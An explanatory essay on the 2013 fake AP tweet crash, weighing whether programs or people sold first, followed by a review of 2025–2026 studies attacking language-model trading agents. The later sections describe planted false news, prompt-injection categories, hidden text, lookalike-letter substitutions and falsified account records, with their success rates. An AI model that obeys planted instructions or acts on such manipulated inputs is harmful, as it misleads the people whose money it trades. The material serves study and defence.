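One of the researchers' checks avoids the size problem. They calculated how concentrated the supply of liquidity was in each security, using equal numbers of trades before and after the tweet. On a scale where 1 means a single participant supplied everything, the average was 0.585 before the tweet and rose by about 0.04 afterward. The model predicts this real change in participants' shares, but the calculation doesn't show which participants gained.

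The evidence on profits per lot is mixed for Toronto and stronger for New York. With only 1,144 lots in the first-reaction window, the Toronto loss is borderline statistically significant. Neither the early loss nor the later gain appeared when a steady trend over time replaced the two windows. But the same main test on Nasdaq trades in SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, showed an early loss of 53 US cents per lot and a later gain of 39 cents, both highly significant. The Nasdaq records don't identify brokers, so they can't show whether faster firms avoided the loss.

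### Did liquidity really disappear?

The trading records support the critics less than the quotations from traders do. On Nasdaq, SPY's spread almost doubled at its peak, which fits a withdrawal by market makers. But trading in the fund rose to 37 times its earlier rate, and traders added new orders to the book much faster than before as well as removing old ones. In Toronto, the median spread among the 489 securities that fell widened by only about 7%, from 21.9 basis points in the morning to 22.1 in the first-reaction window and 23.5 during the rest of the fall.

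Fast firms did not stay away for long either. Between 13:08:10 and 13:10:00, while prices were still falling, faster participants supplied much more liquidity than they had in the morning. Baldauf and Mollner chose the event partly because it was fairly small. They argue that a larger fall would probably have triggered the programs' safety thresholds, whereas the critics believe that programs did shut down. Neither side had the programs' logs. Narang's decision shows that at least one firm pulled back on purpose, but not how many others did.

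These figures are inconclusive because the spread measures only the best price on each side. If a market maker cuts an offer to buy at $99.99 from 5,000 shares to 100, the spread stays the same, but almost all the liquidity at that price is gone. Nanex complained about this kind of loss. The exchange's data included the number of shares on offer at the best prices, but Baldauf and Mollner studied who supplied liquidity and at what profit, and didn't estimate how much the withdrawal added to the fall.

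Such an estimate would require knowing how far prices should have fallen. If a real attack would lower share prices by 3%, and traders thought the report had a one-in-three chance of being true, a 1% fall was justified and the market amplified nothing. If only a 0.3% fall was justified, most of the actual fall was amplification. The quick recovery fits both possibilities, since a denial would reverse a justified fall as well as an exaggerated one.

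Market structure also can't explain why the crash happened when it did. The same exchanges and programs had been operating that morning. SPY typically moved 0.85% between its high and low over a whole day that year, but after the tweet it fell 0.97% in just over two minutes. At most, market structure determined how far and how fast prices fell once the tweet had prompted people and programs to sell.

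### What the critics wanted to change

If the market caused the crash, the remedy lies with exchanges and regulators. Arnuk and Saluzzi argue in *Fake Tweets and Broken Markets* that no regulator can control what appears on news sites and social media around the world, so regulators should make markets better at coping with it. They ask in the post, which opens with limericks about the crash, whether Twitter or "a market structure chock full of shame" is to blame.

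Sal Arnuk and Saluzzi wanted regulators to consider a speed limit on trading. They pointed out that exchanges already impose a kind of limit by giving customers in the same data centre cables of equal length. They also wanted an end to "maker-taker" pricing, in which an exchange pays traders whose waiting orders get filled and charges those who trade against them. The Toronto exchange paid about a third of a cent per share. They thought such payments encouraged firms to race to the front of the queue. They said five to ten years of faster trading had narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares by a fraction of a penny, but had also brought higher costs for investors, more frequent crashes and a loss of confidence. Their post includes no measurements of these harms.

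In their review of earlier research, Baldauf and Mollner report that most studies associate high-frequency trading with narrower spreads and more accurate prices. Other studies link it to higher costs for large investors or to worse price swings in turbulent periods.

Market makers say they can offer good prices only because they can cancel orders. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) compares a waiting order to an option that anyone in the market can use. After bad news, an old offer to buy is priced too high, and whoever sells first profits at the buyer's expense. A firm that can't withdraw such offers will quote less generous prices from the start. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and would lose from limits on cancellation, but the break-even equation leads to the same conclusion.

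Economists who share the critics' dislike of the speed race have proposed changing how exchanges handle orders rather than keeping market makers in place. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, find that fast trading narrows spreads but leaves informed traders less time to profit from what they know, so those traders produce less information. One of their two remedies is to delay every order except cancellations, which would make it easier for market makers to leave. The other, proposed by Cramton and colleagues, is to replace continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second. All orders in an auction trade at one price, so arriving slightly earlier brings no advantage.

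Either change would protect market makers from losing a race by microseconds, but neither would have stopped people who believed the tweet from selling. The fall lasted more than two minutes. With an auction every tenth of a second, that is more than 1,200 auctions, and the price in each would still have depended on how many traders wanted to sell and how many would buy.

### A program that reads only prices

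Kaltbaum knew something was wrong before he saw the tweet. He was watching the Dow drop and thought, "Who is getting bombed?" In his experience, the market fell that fast only when something terrible had happened, so he opened Twitter to find out what it was.

A program can also pick up news from prices. Baldauf and Mollner include price movements in related securities among the signals that market makers use to update their quotes. For example, a program with no connection to Twitter might make a market in the Toronto index fund and read only the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago. When other traders sell the futures because of the tweet, the program cancels its offer to buy the fund and posts a lower one. If it also follows trends, it sells.

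This program's sensing breadth is very narrow because its only input is a series of numbers from one exchange. But those numbers reflect the decisions of people and programs that read all kinds of sources. Any event that makes enough of them trade will change those numbers, so news can strongly affect the program even though it reads none.

The price also doesn't help in judging the report, because a 0.95% fall looks the same whether the cause is a bomb, a stolen password or one very large seller. A program that read only prices had to wait for other traders to act on the denial at 13:10:02, which a program that read text could have used directly.

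A program that ignores text still has some protection, because misleading it through prices normally takes a great deal of money. The hackers didn't need any, because traders who believed the tweet drove prices down by selling.

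## Whether programs or people sold first

Whether the 2013 crash counts against news-reading algorithms depends partly on whether people or programs sold first. If people did, the crash does little to weaken the case for limiting programs to placing orders. If a program did, it set off a 1% fall across the US market even though it could only place orders, and supporters of that limit would have to argue that such a fall is harmless.

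No published record identifies the first seller. The evidence is mostly traders' impressions, statements by companies that sold data or software to trading firms, and one timing measurement.

### A keyword program at a small firm

Many traders blamed computers within hours, mainly because prices had fallen so fast. *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013), a Bloomberg report from the same afternoon, quotes Rick Fier of Conifer Securities, who bought shares during the dip: "No human believed the story." Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, told NPR's Zarroli that the speed almost certainly came from programs trading on purchased news feeds. But an unnamed person at an algorithmic trading firm told CNBC that computers had mostly cancelled orders, not started trades. ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank, reprinted the explanation.

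The speed of the fall is weak evidence of whether programs or people sold first. The fall lasted more than two minutes, long enough for people to take part, and programs that follow prices would have accelerated it whoever started it. Some people took the tweet seriously. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see that nothing was happening there. Even so, Corpina thought programs reading headlines might have started the selling.

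The most specific account appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 May. Rogow (2013) wrote in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that the selling began with a program that searched trusted sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The firm behind it might have been small. A senior programmer at a New Jersey trading firm said that any computer science major could write such a program in less than a day. Alexei Miller, an executive at the software company DataArt, said that the cost of testing a trading idea had fallen from $1 million to $10,000.

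A keyword rule would have matched the tweet, but these statements show only that a small firm could have started the selling. Rogow presents the program as fact without citing any trading record, and adds that regulators had not found the firm. Miller also had something to gain from the story, because DataArt builds custom software and benefits if small firms believe they can afford a trading program. DataArt keeps a copy of the article on its website.

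A small firm could not have caused a 1% fall on its own. In the earlier price-impact example, selling $10 million of an index fund lowers its price by 0.1%. That might be enough to make price-following programs sell, but other traders would have to cause the remaining 0.9%.

### How many firms traded on Twitter

A program could have sold first only if it was connected to Twitter or to another feed that carried the tweet. Businessweek asked several companies about this the day after the crash. The New York Times' *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise* (2013) and Flanagan's *Traders, Investors Eye Social Media* (2013) give two further estimates.

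| Company | Business | What it or its executive reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RavenPack | Sells filtered and scored news | A few high-frequency firms put raw tweets straight into their programs | Businessweek |
| Gnip | Resells Twitter's full feed | "Over a dozen" quantitative hedge funds, each managing at least $1 billion, buy the full feed | Businessweek |
| DataSift | Resells filtered tweets | More than 20 clients in financial services | The New York Times |
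| Tradeworx | High-frequency trading | A few firms trade on raw tweets, but probably not many or large ones | Businessweek |
| OneMarketData | Sells market-data software | Few firms use social media to seek trading profits, but many are investigating it | Flanagan |

The Gnip and DataSift figures are for customers, who did not necessarily trade on tweets, and both companies had a reason to advertise their popularity. A fund can study tweets, or show them to its staff, without letting a program trade on them. Bloomberg, a DataSift client, displayed selected tweets on its terminals for people to read. Rob Bailey, DataSift's chief executive, said he did not know whether any client had traded on the false tweet.

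The RavenPack and Tradeworx statements address the question more directly, though neither company's chief could name a firm. RavenPack's Armando Gonzalez was repeating what clients had told him. He called the use of raw tweets irresponsible, and his company sold the filtered alternative to 12 of the 20 top-performing quantitative hedge funds. Manoj Narang of Tradeworx had the opposite interest, since firms like his were being blamed for the crash. Both men said "a few", which makes that the best available estimate.

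Narang argued that tweets were too noisy, and their history too short, for a firm to risk much money on patterns in them. This is a good argument about programs that learn from past data, but it doesn't apply to a keyword rule, which someone can write without any data.

Firms that traded on news were often cautious about Twitter. Flyberry Capital traded commodity futures around news events, but its co-founder Zeid Barakat said he had stayed out because he lacked the data to model a trade, Opalesque reported. Advanced Trading described a survey of 50 market professionals and academics, who overwhelmingly thought social media could help traders beat the market but were very sceptical about using it. A program could still have sold first, because it would have taken only one.

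### The fifteen-second gap

The main evidence that people sold first comes from Eric Hunsader of Nanex, who told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader concluded that people had traded first.

Bloomberg's *Speed Traders Meet Nightmare on Elm Street With Nanex* calls Hunsader, of the market data company Nanex, the "nemesis" of high-frequency traders. He found that they did not start the fall, though he blamed them for deepening it. His finding is more believable because it does not support his usual complaint about them.

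Richard Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters' automated news feeds, also thought people were the more likely cause. He pointed out in The Trade's *Don't make a hash of it!* that the tweet had reached millions of followers on several platforms. He told The New York Times that hundreds of thousands of financial professionals would have seen it, though he thought electronic trading had made the fall worse. Brown offered no trading data, and his business sold news to trading programs and stood to lose if customers or regulators blamed those programs. But he was right that the false report was widely visible, since it also appeared on Bloomberg's terminals, which had more than 310,000 subscribers.

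Fifteen seconds is long enough for a person to read the tweet and sell. The tweet has 12 words, which take about three seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A trader already at a screen would have another 12 seconds to decide and enter a sale.

A program could also have taken 15 seconds, depending on how the firm had set it up. For example, a cheap program might check Twitter for new posts every 30 seconds instead of receiving a continuous feed, and so find a tweet 15 seconds late on average. Ordinary processing was too fast to explain such a delay. DataSift filtered tweets in two to three milliseconds, and even RavenPack's full scoring took only about a quarter of a second in 2016.

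Another program might wait for retweets as a sign that a report is important. R&D World reported 4,000 retweets in under five minutes, an average of more than 13 a second. At that rate, there would have been about 200 in the first 15 seconds, but retweeting probably began more slowly. If the rate rose steadily from zero over five minutes, there would have been only about ten in the first 15 seconds. A program set to sell after some number of retweets between ten and 200 could therefore have sold at about the right moment.

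These explanations are most plausible if very few programs were reading Twitter. Suppose that one in five such programs has a long delay and the rest sell within a second. The chance that no program sells in the first second is 20% with one program, 0.8% with three if their delays are independent, and practically zero with 12. Firms that shared a slow vendor would share its delay, so the true chances would be somewhat higher. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a dozen large funds trading on the raw feed, and much easier with Rogow's single small firm.

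Hunsader had to infer from the pattern of activity that high-frequency firms were reacting, because public market data generally don't show who sent an order or made a trade. Programs that follow prices react within milliseconds to any sudden sale, so they would appear in the data almost immediately whether a person or a program had made that sale. A small early sale could also go unnoticed. Based on Baldauf and Mollner's figures, about 1,100 shares a second of SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, were trading on Nasdaq before the tweet. A program that sold another 1,000 would hardly have stood out, although such a small sale would also have been less likely to start a crash.

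Clock errors are a smaller problem. Baldauf and Mollner allowed for a difference of up to ten seconds between Twitter's clock and the exchanges'. Even with a difference that large, a gap of at least five seconds would remain, which is very slow for a program with a direct feed.

Other evidence on timing is too rough to help much. Andrew Frankel, a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, mentioned "nine, 10, 11 seconds" to The New York Times, but it isn't clear whether he meant the delay before the fall or part of the fall itself. He also said traders then asked why prices had dropped, so at least some people on the floor learned of the report after others had sold.

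A blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, puts the start of the selling two minutes after the tweet, based on its author's charts. Rounding probably explains the delay, which would otherwise be strong evidence that people sold first. The tweet's time rounds down to 1:07 p.m., while a chart that labels each minute by its end would show a sale 15 seconds later under 1:09. The post's better argument, which doesn't depend on timing, is that people would have sold on such news long before high-speed trading existed. The Dow fell about 3% on the day of President Kennedy's assassination.

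The gap suggests that people were somewhat more likely than programs to have sold first. It is strong evidence against many fast programs having sold as soon as the tweet appeared, but only weak evidence against one program having sold first if it was slow or designed to wait.

### What regulators looked into

A week after the tweet, the FBI, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, were all investigating, according to the Associated Press (2013). SEC spokesman John Nester, quoted in Daily Kos' *SEC and CFTC join investigation AP Twitter hack*, said the agency's procedure is to establish the facts first and to examine both an event's trigger and its repercussions.

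The New York Times reported that the CFTC examined 28 futures contracts in the five minutes before and after the hack, looking for unusual trades and for investors who had benefited. This is a good way to find someone who knew about the false report in advance, but it is less suited to finding the first honest seller, who may have lost money.

The CFTC's technology advisers discussed the crash on 30 April, but the transcript, *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013), shows that attention quickly moved away from the sellers. Commissioner Scott O'Malia asked what to do about "scrape and trade" algorithms, which read electronic messages and trade automatically. Much of the discussion that followed was about computer security and the exchanges' safeguards. Bryan Durkin of CME, the largest US futures exchange, said that S&P 500 futures had fallen from 1573 to 1557 and recovered within five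 minutes, with plenty of liquidity and no gaps in prices. Chuck Vice of ICE, another exchange, thought it was hopeless to try to anticipate every source of bad orders or data, and preferred to build better brakes on trading. Both men had an interest in showing that their markets had worked.

Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at CME, recalled that false rumours of a president's assassination used to reach the market a couple of times a year. He did not know of anyone who had traced one, though tracing them had not been his job.

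Bart Chilton, another commissioner, was the most critical of fast traders. In *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013) said they had probably made money both as the market fell and as it recovered, but he named no firm and gave no figures. HuffPost's *AP Twitter Debacle Shows Why Companies Should Be Fined* reports that he had also asked the agency's lawyers about company security, specifically whether a company breaks the law if hackers use its account to spread false information.

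Regulators had not identified the first seller by 6 May, when Rogow's article appeared. FierceFinanceIT (2013) reported three days later that some observers thought the seller might never be identified, and no regulator is known to have named a firm since. The lack of a name is weak evidence of whether a program was involved, because investigators had little reason to name a firm that had probably broken no rule by selling on a report it believed.

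The CFTC responded mainly with a consultation paper on automated trading, which it had published by September, according to *Opening Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia* (O'Malia, 2013). The agency had begun work on the paper well before the tweet.

In an October 2026 study of fabricated news, Wang and Saxena wrote that they knew of no published estimate of how many news-reading programs were involved in 2013. They therefore declined to use the $136 billion fall in market value to estimate how many programs it takes to cause such a crash.

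### Records that could identify the first seller

Regulators have traced the start of a crash before. Almost everyone blamed high-frequency traders after the flash crash of May 2010, according to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*. That October, the SEC and the CFTC reported that the crash had started with an asset manager trying to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures in about 20 minutes. Two people who knew the findings identified the firm as Waddell & Reed, according to a Bloomberg report by Wang and colleagues.

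Researchers can't identify a seller in this way from the records they have used for 2013. Toronto's records don't name clients and are timed only to the second. Nasdaq's records include 296.8 million messages from that day, each timed to the nanosecond, but Baldauf and Mollner could have identified the broker behind the waiting order for at most 0.86% of the SPY shares traded.

The SEC had a better tool for timing, a system called MIDAS that Narang's firm, Tradeworx, had supplied. MIDAS combines data from many exchanges and uses satellite signals to correct clocks that drift apart. Tradeworx told the CFTC committee that the system could show the state of the markets at any moment, down to the microsecond. MIDAS could help locate the first unusual sale, but the exchange feeds it collects don't generally identify the client behind an order.

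Even the futures regulator, the CFTC, had trouble seeing who controlled an account. In *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee*, Gensler (2013) urged fellow commissioners to finish a rule on "ownership and control reporting", which would let the agency identify who owned and controlled futures accounts.

To settle the question, investigators would need a record of every order in shares and futures from about 13:07:50 to 13:08:10, with all times corrected to a single clock, showing who the client was and whether a person or a program entered the order. They could then look for the first sales that were too large or too numerous to be ordinary trading.

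Client-level data would still not show why a program sold. To find that out, investigators would need the program's log and the time when Twitter or a reseller delivered the tweet to the firm. If the program sold after receiving the tweet but before prices moved, and the log showed a match for "explosion" and "White House", a news-reading algorithm sold first. If the earliest unusual sales came from people at terminals, Hunsader was right. If they came from a program that read only prices, investigators would have to look for an earlier, smaller sale that triggered it.

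## Fabricated news and language-model traders

Researchers can run a trading program twice, once with a false report and once without, a comparison that is impossible for the real market of 23 April 2013. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with trading programs that use language models. By then, the use of such programs had spread from professional firms to ordinary investors.

### Trading agents for retail customers

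On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. At first an agent could trade only shares, and only with money that the customer had put into a separate account. Robinhood warns in its terms that it doesn't supervise or audit these agents, and that the customer bears any losses.

Customers opened more than 150,000 such accounts in four months. In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, which require no technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access and could choose GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Interactive Brokers, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase also let customers use agents.

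These products tightly limit the money an agent can spend but let it draw on a very wide range of data. A Robinhood agent can spend only what is in its own account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. For a few dollars a month, the customer can add feeds that track weather forecasts or social-media chatter, and satellite images are to follow.

Customers who connect an outside agent get weaker action confinement, because Robinhood controls only what the agent does at Robinhood. The same agent may be able to send email or browse the web. It may also be able to make purchases, since Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day as agent trading.

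### An agent that can only trade

Wang and Saxena tested a much purer case in their October 2026 study of fabricated news. Their agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It has no tools, so it can't look anything up or send a message. For each stock, it receives recent prices, technical indicators, its current holding, the available cash and some news. It returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and two exit prices, one for taking a profit and one for limiting a loss.

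The researchers recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added one planted item and asked again, usually ten times. They counted a success whenever the action or the number of shares changed. The study covers 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. The researchers also repeated the original decisions 150 times with nothing planted, and none changed, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the results.

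The main experiment compared information injection with prompt injection.

| What the researchers planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false fact | 79% |
| False technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 51% |
| All false evidence | 62% |
| Instructions that claim authority | 23% |
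| Instructions to change the task | 17% |
| Instructions to ignore limits | 9% |
| Instructions to misuse tools | 7% |
| All instructions | 14% |

The agent has no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended. Excluding these instructions raises the average for the rest to 16%.

The low figure for instructions supports the view that limiting a program to placing orders keeps it safe. Strangers could seldom take control of the agent by giving it commands, and when they did, they could only change its trade. The high figure for false evidence fits the opposing view. The agent stayed within its permitted actions in every run, but a few sentences of false evidence usually changed which action it took.

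Whoever wrote the false report also largely determined the direction of the trade. In another 990 runs with 22 kinds of invented event, the agent changed its decision 543 times, and 87% of those changes followed the direction the report implied. Most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news. Invented regulatory and legal events changed 67% of decisions, while vague stories about a stock's momentum changed 26%.

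The 62% figure shows how strongly the agent responds to reports of important company news, whether they are true or false. It doesn't measure gullibility, because a good news trader should often change its decision after reading such a report, and Wang and Saxena didn't test genuine breaking news of the same kind for comparison. The figure also counts a cancelled purchase, which may cost nothing, the same as a large sale.

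The agent's other inputs sometimes protected it. False indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. According to Wang and Saxena, the real indicators already supported buying, and the false ones couldn't outweigh them. This fits the argument that extra inputs can make a program safer, provided they bear on the claim in question. Prices and indicators don't show whether an executive has committed fraud, and a concrete false claim changed every decision to buy.

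### Signs of credibility

To find out which features of false reports influenced the agent, the researchers edited the reports without changing the alleged event. One report had changed the agent's decision every time, but it never did so once they removed either its named source or its sign of urgency. Presenting reports as unconfirmed cut their success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference.

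The agent was evidently responding to how a report looked, since it had no way to check what had happened. But the drop from 100% to zero comes from five runs of each version of one claim about one stock, so it may not be typical. Wang and Saxena also cite a study by Lu and Zhang in which the claimed publisher of a false article made no difference to a model's forecasts.

The agent was much better at identifying which company a report concerned. A false report about a different company changed its decision only 7% of the time. A relevance score also identifies which company a report concerns, but it would not have protected against the Associated Press tweet.

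Adding more news didn't help either. The researchers added up to 240 other headlines for three of the stocks, and the false report still changed the decision every time. Those headlines were general market commentary, recycled from a pool of 12 items, and none of them contradicted the false report, as a denial from the company would have. Such a denial might have offered some protection.

### Why the text alone is not enough

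A filter can read each item and block suspicious ones before they reach the agent. This can work against planted instructions, because a command addressed to a language model doesn't look like news. But the filter can miss a false report that looks exactly like a true one.

Suppose an agent receives 100 reports that a company's chief executive has resigned, all written in the same style, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. A filter that judges only the text cannot tell the true reports from the false ones. If it blocks half the reports, it will on average block 45 true ones and 5 false ones, and a tenth of those that get through will still be false. A stricter filter would block more true reports without making the rest more reliable.

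More generally, if true and false reports contain the same mix of wording, then for any such filter

P(blocked | false) = P(blocked | true)

A program that reads only the text of a news report can tell a fake report from a real one only by its wording. The Associated Press tweet departed from the agency's usual style, so a filter that checked for that style might have caught it. But the hackers could have matched the style by reading a few of the agency's earlier tweets.

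Wang and Saxena make this argument only about filters that judge one item at a time from its text. A check that uses other information, such as a second source, can do better. They present the argument as a claim about how much true and false reports overlap in practice, and support it with the edited reports, where the features that made a false claim effective also appear in real breaking news. They didn't measure how well an actual filter separates real reports from invented ones.

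### Larger models and cautious settings

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their most effective items with two more capable OpenAI models, on five stocks with three runs each.

| Planted item | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete false fact (two items) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim about market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Sources that seem to agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
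| Average of all five | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o disregarded the false indicators and the apparent agreement between sources. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real market data in its input, which contradicted both. A false fact about the company still worked 93% of the time, and nothing in the input contradicted it.

They conclude that GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, is no better a defence than GPT-4o, and the two models' averages are almost equal. But a concrete false fact, the item most like the Associated Press tweet, changed GPT-5's decision less than half as often as GPT-4o's, and never changed it on the two stocks that GPT-5 would otherwise have left alone. GPT-5 did worse on false indicators. Each figure for a single item comes from only 15 runs.

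For some models, the effect of the false report also depended on how the researchers presented it. In the main experiment, they added it at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. In a test of four models from three companies, they compared this version with an unlabelled one at the top of the news. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision with the labelled version, but did so 46% of the time with the unlabelled one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 34% to 60%. GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed their decisions about 70% of the time with either version.

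Real hackers don't label their false reports, so the 62% in the main experiment may be too low for real conditions. The test of four models, however, used only three stocks and the 12 reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so its percentages are useful for comparing the two presentations but not as general rates.

All these models are older than the ones Robinhood offers, and the newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5. Wang and Saxena defend using a small model by saying that a retail trader needs quick, cheap decisions. That was a reasonable assumption, but models of the same ability have since become much cheaper, and Robinhood's customers can choose far more capable ones. GPT-5's restraint on two stocks suggests that newer models may give less weight to unconfirmed reports, but it is not enough to show that they are safe.

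A cautious setting made the agent reluctant to start a trade but did not protect trades it had already planned. The researchers tested the agent on five stocks, and false reports changed 70% of its decisions in aggressive mode, 55% in medium mode and 28% in conservative mode. In conservative mode, the rate was zero for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, where the agent would have held anyway. It was 70% for Amazon and Tesla, which the agent was about to buy, and for Tesla that was higher than in aggressive mode.

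### Several agents instead of one

Some trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, each ending with the same trading agent:

- In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In a star, three analysts separately study the company, the price data and the market mood. An aggregator combines their views for the trader.
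- In a debate, three analysts form their own views and discuss them for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

The researchers scored the results in two ways, because a team might make different decisions from a single agent even on ordinary news.

| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
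| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story appeared in what the analysts wrote in every run of every arrangement. In the star and chain arrangements, the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus, even though, as in the simulated prediction market, having more agents did not provide more independent evidence.

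The star had the best result of any defence in the study, 9%, without reducing the number of news sources or possible actions. This counts against any simple version of the wide-inputs argument, because two agents with the same feed and the same possible orders can differ greatly in how easily they are misled.

But the star's three analysts all read the same news, so they had no more evidence than the single agent that the report was false. They were just more hesitant, and would probably hesitate over a true report too. On ordinary news, the star and the single agent each traded only one stock in eight. Wang and Saxena didn't test the star on genuine breaking news, so the caution that protects it from false reports may also make it miss real opportunities. It also needs several model calls for each decision, which gives faster traders time to act first.

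### What a wrong decision costs

To see whether the changed decisions lost money, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 plus another $10,000 in borrowed money. A single false report made almost no difference to the final balance. An agent given false good news every day finished an average of $1,309 ahead of one given no false news, mainly because one of the stocks, Micron, rose sharply. With false bad news every day, the agent finished $309 behind.

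These are small losses for an agent under constant attack, and they give some support to the argument that a mistaken order does limited harm. But luck had much to do with it. The false good news led the agent to take larger positions, which paid off because most of the stocks were rising. Even so, the largest drop in its balance along the way was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. With about $16,000 in one stock, a fall of 62.5% would have cost the owner all $10,000, and a larger fall could have left a debt. The $1 million account in the earlier example avoided this risk because borrowing was banned.

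In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured the cost over a longer period. Their simulated system traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. One part predicted prices from past prices, and a language model scored the headlines. The system combined the two into one score for each stock and bought or sold when that score was far enough from zero.

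The researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways a human reader wouldn't notice, then ran the trading software over the full 14 months. They repeated this for every stock and every day with news. One alteration replaced letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet, so the software no longer recognised the company. The other added negative text that only the software could read.

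| System | Return over 14 months |
|---|---|
| Prices only | 7.9% |
| Prices and genuine news | 19.2% |
| With hidden negative text on one day, on average | 16.0% |
| With an unrecognisable company name on one day, on average | 15.6% |
| Worst single day | 1.5% |

On average, a system that read news and was misled once still earned about twice as much as one that used only prices. This is evidence against cutting a program's inputs as a precaution, at least if attacks are rare. But in the worst case, which involved Tesla on 28 February 2024, the news-reading system ended up with much less than the price-only system.

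Losing a day's headlines reduced returns slightly more than reading them with the wrong tone. The company-name alteration only kept the software from connecting genuine news to the stock, without adding a false claim, yet the average return still fell by 3.7 percentage points. One day probably had such a large effect because trades build on one another, since a missed purchase leaves cash that the system then spends on something else. An alteration could also raise returns by luck, as when one altered day for Nvidia increased the final return by 4.6 points.

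The effect depended heavily on the language model. With OpenAI's o3, which often recognised the substituted letters, the final return changed by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 and about 4 for models trained on financial text. Yet the financial models generally earned more on genuine news, so a firm that chose its model by past profit would tend to pick a vulnerable one. Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a small program that reverses the letter substitutions. This kind of repair can't fix an ordinary false sentence, which has no hidden changes to reverse.

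The researchers also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said using AI for news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. The researchers chose whom to invite, and about a third replied, so these figures don't represent the whole industry.

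### Fixed steps and false account records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of language-model trader. An adaptive agent chooses which tools to use and when, while a procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks over one month of past prices, with no trading costs. The researchers then replaced some of the news with invented crises and breakthroughs.

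| Agent | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Most invested in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Procedural, undisturbed | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Procedural, false news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's return under false news as close to its normal result, but their tables show a lower normal return, about 0.9%. It is hard to see why false news would have improved its trading, so the returns are poor evidence of how well it resisted the false stories. The position sizes are more informative. The agent never put more than a fifth of its money into one stock, whether the news was true or false, so no single false story could cost it much. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to its structure and think it still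 acted on the false stories.

This is the best experimental support for limiting what an agent can do, and it suggests that the size of the positions matters more than the list of permitted actions. The adaptive agent also only bought and sold shares, but it put up to 80% of its money into one stock. The false stories made it more likely that the money was in the wrong stock, but they didn't cause the concentration, which also occurred with genuine news.

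The procedural agent did far worse when the researchers falsified its account records instead of its news. They made the records show that it always held certain shares, no matter how many it sold. The agent kept selling, and because the system allowed short selling, it built up a huge bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its money.

Someone who can only post news can't falsify those records, because that requires access to the operator's own system. Even so, the loss exposes a gap in both sides' arguments. The agent only placed orders, so restricting it to orders didn't protect its owner. The false input was a number from the agent's own records, which even a program with very few inputs needs, and not a stranger's post from the open internet. A cap on short positions would have limited the loss only if the software enforcing it had used the broker's records instead of the agent's.

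### The effect on other traders

In all three studies the agents traded at historical prices, which their orders couldn't change, so these replays can show harm only to the agent's owner. They don't test the claim that order-only programs are harmless to others, which was the main point of dispute after the 2013 crash. Wang and Saxena leave the agents' combined effect on prices to future work. The simulated crashes described earlier come from their other study, which compared AI agents in seven fields.

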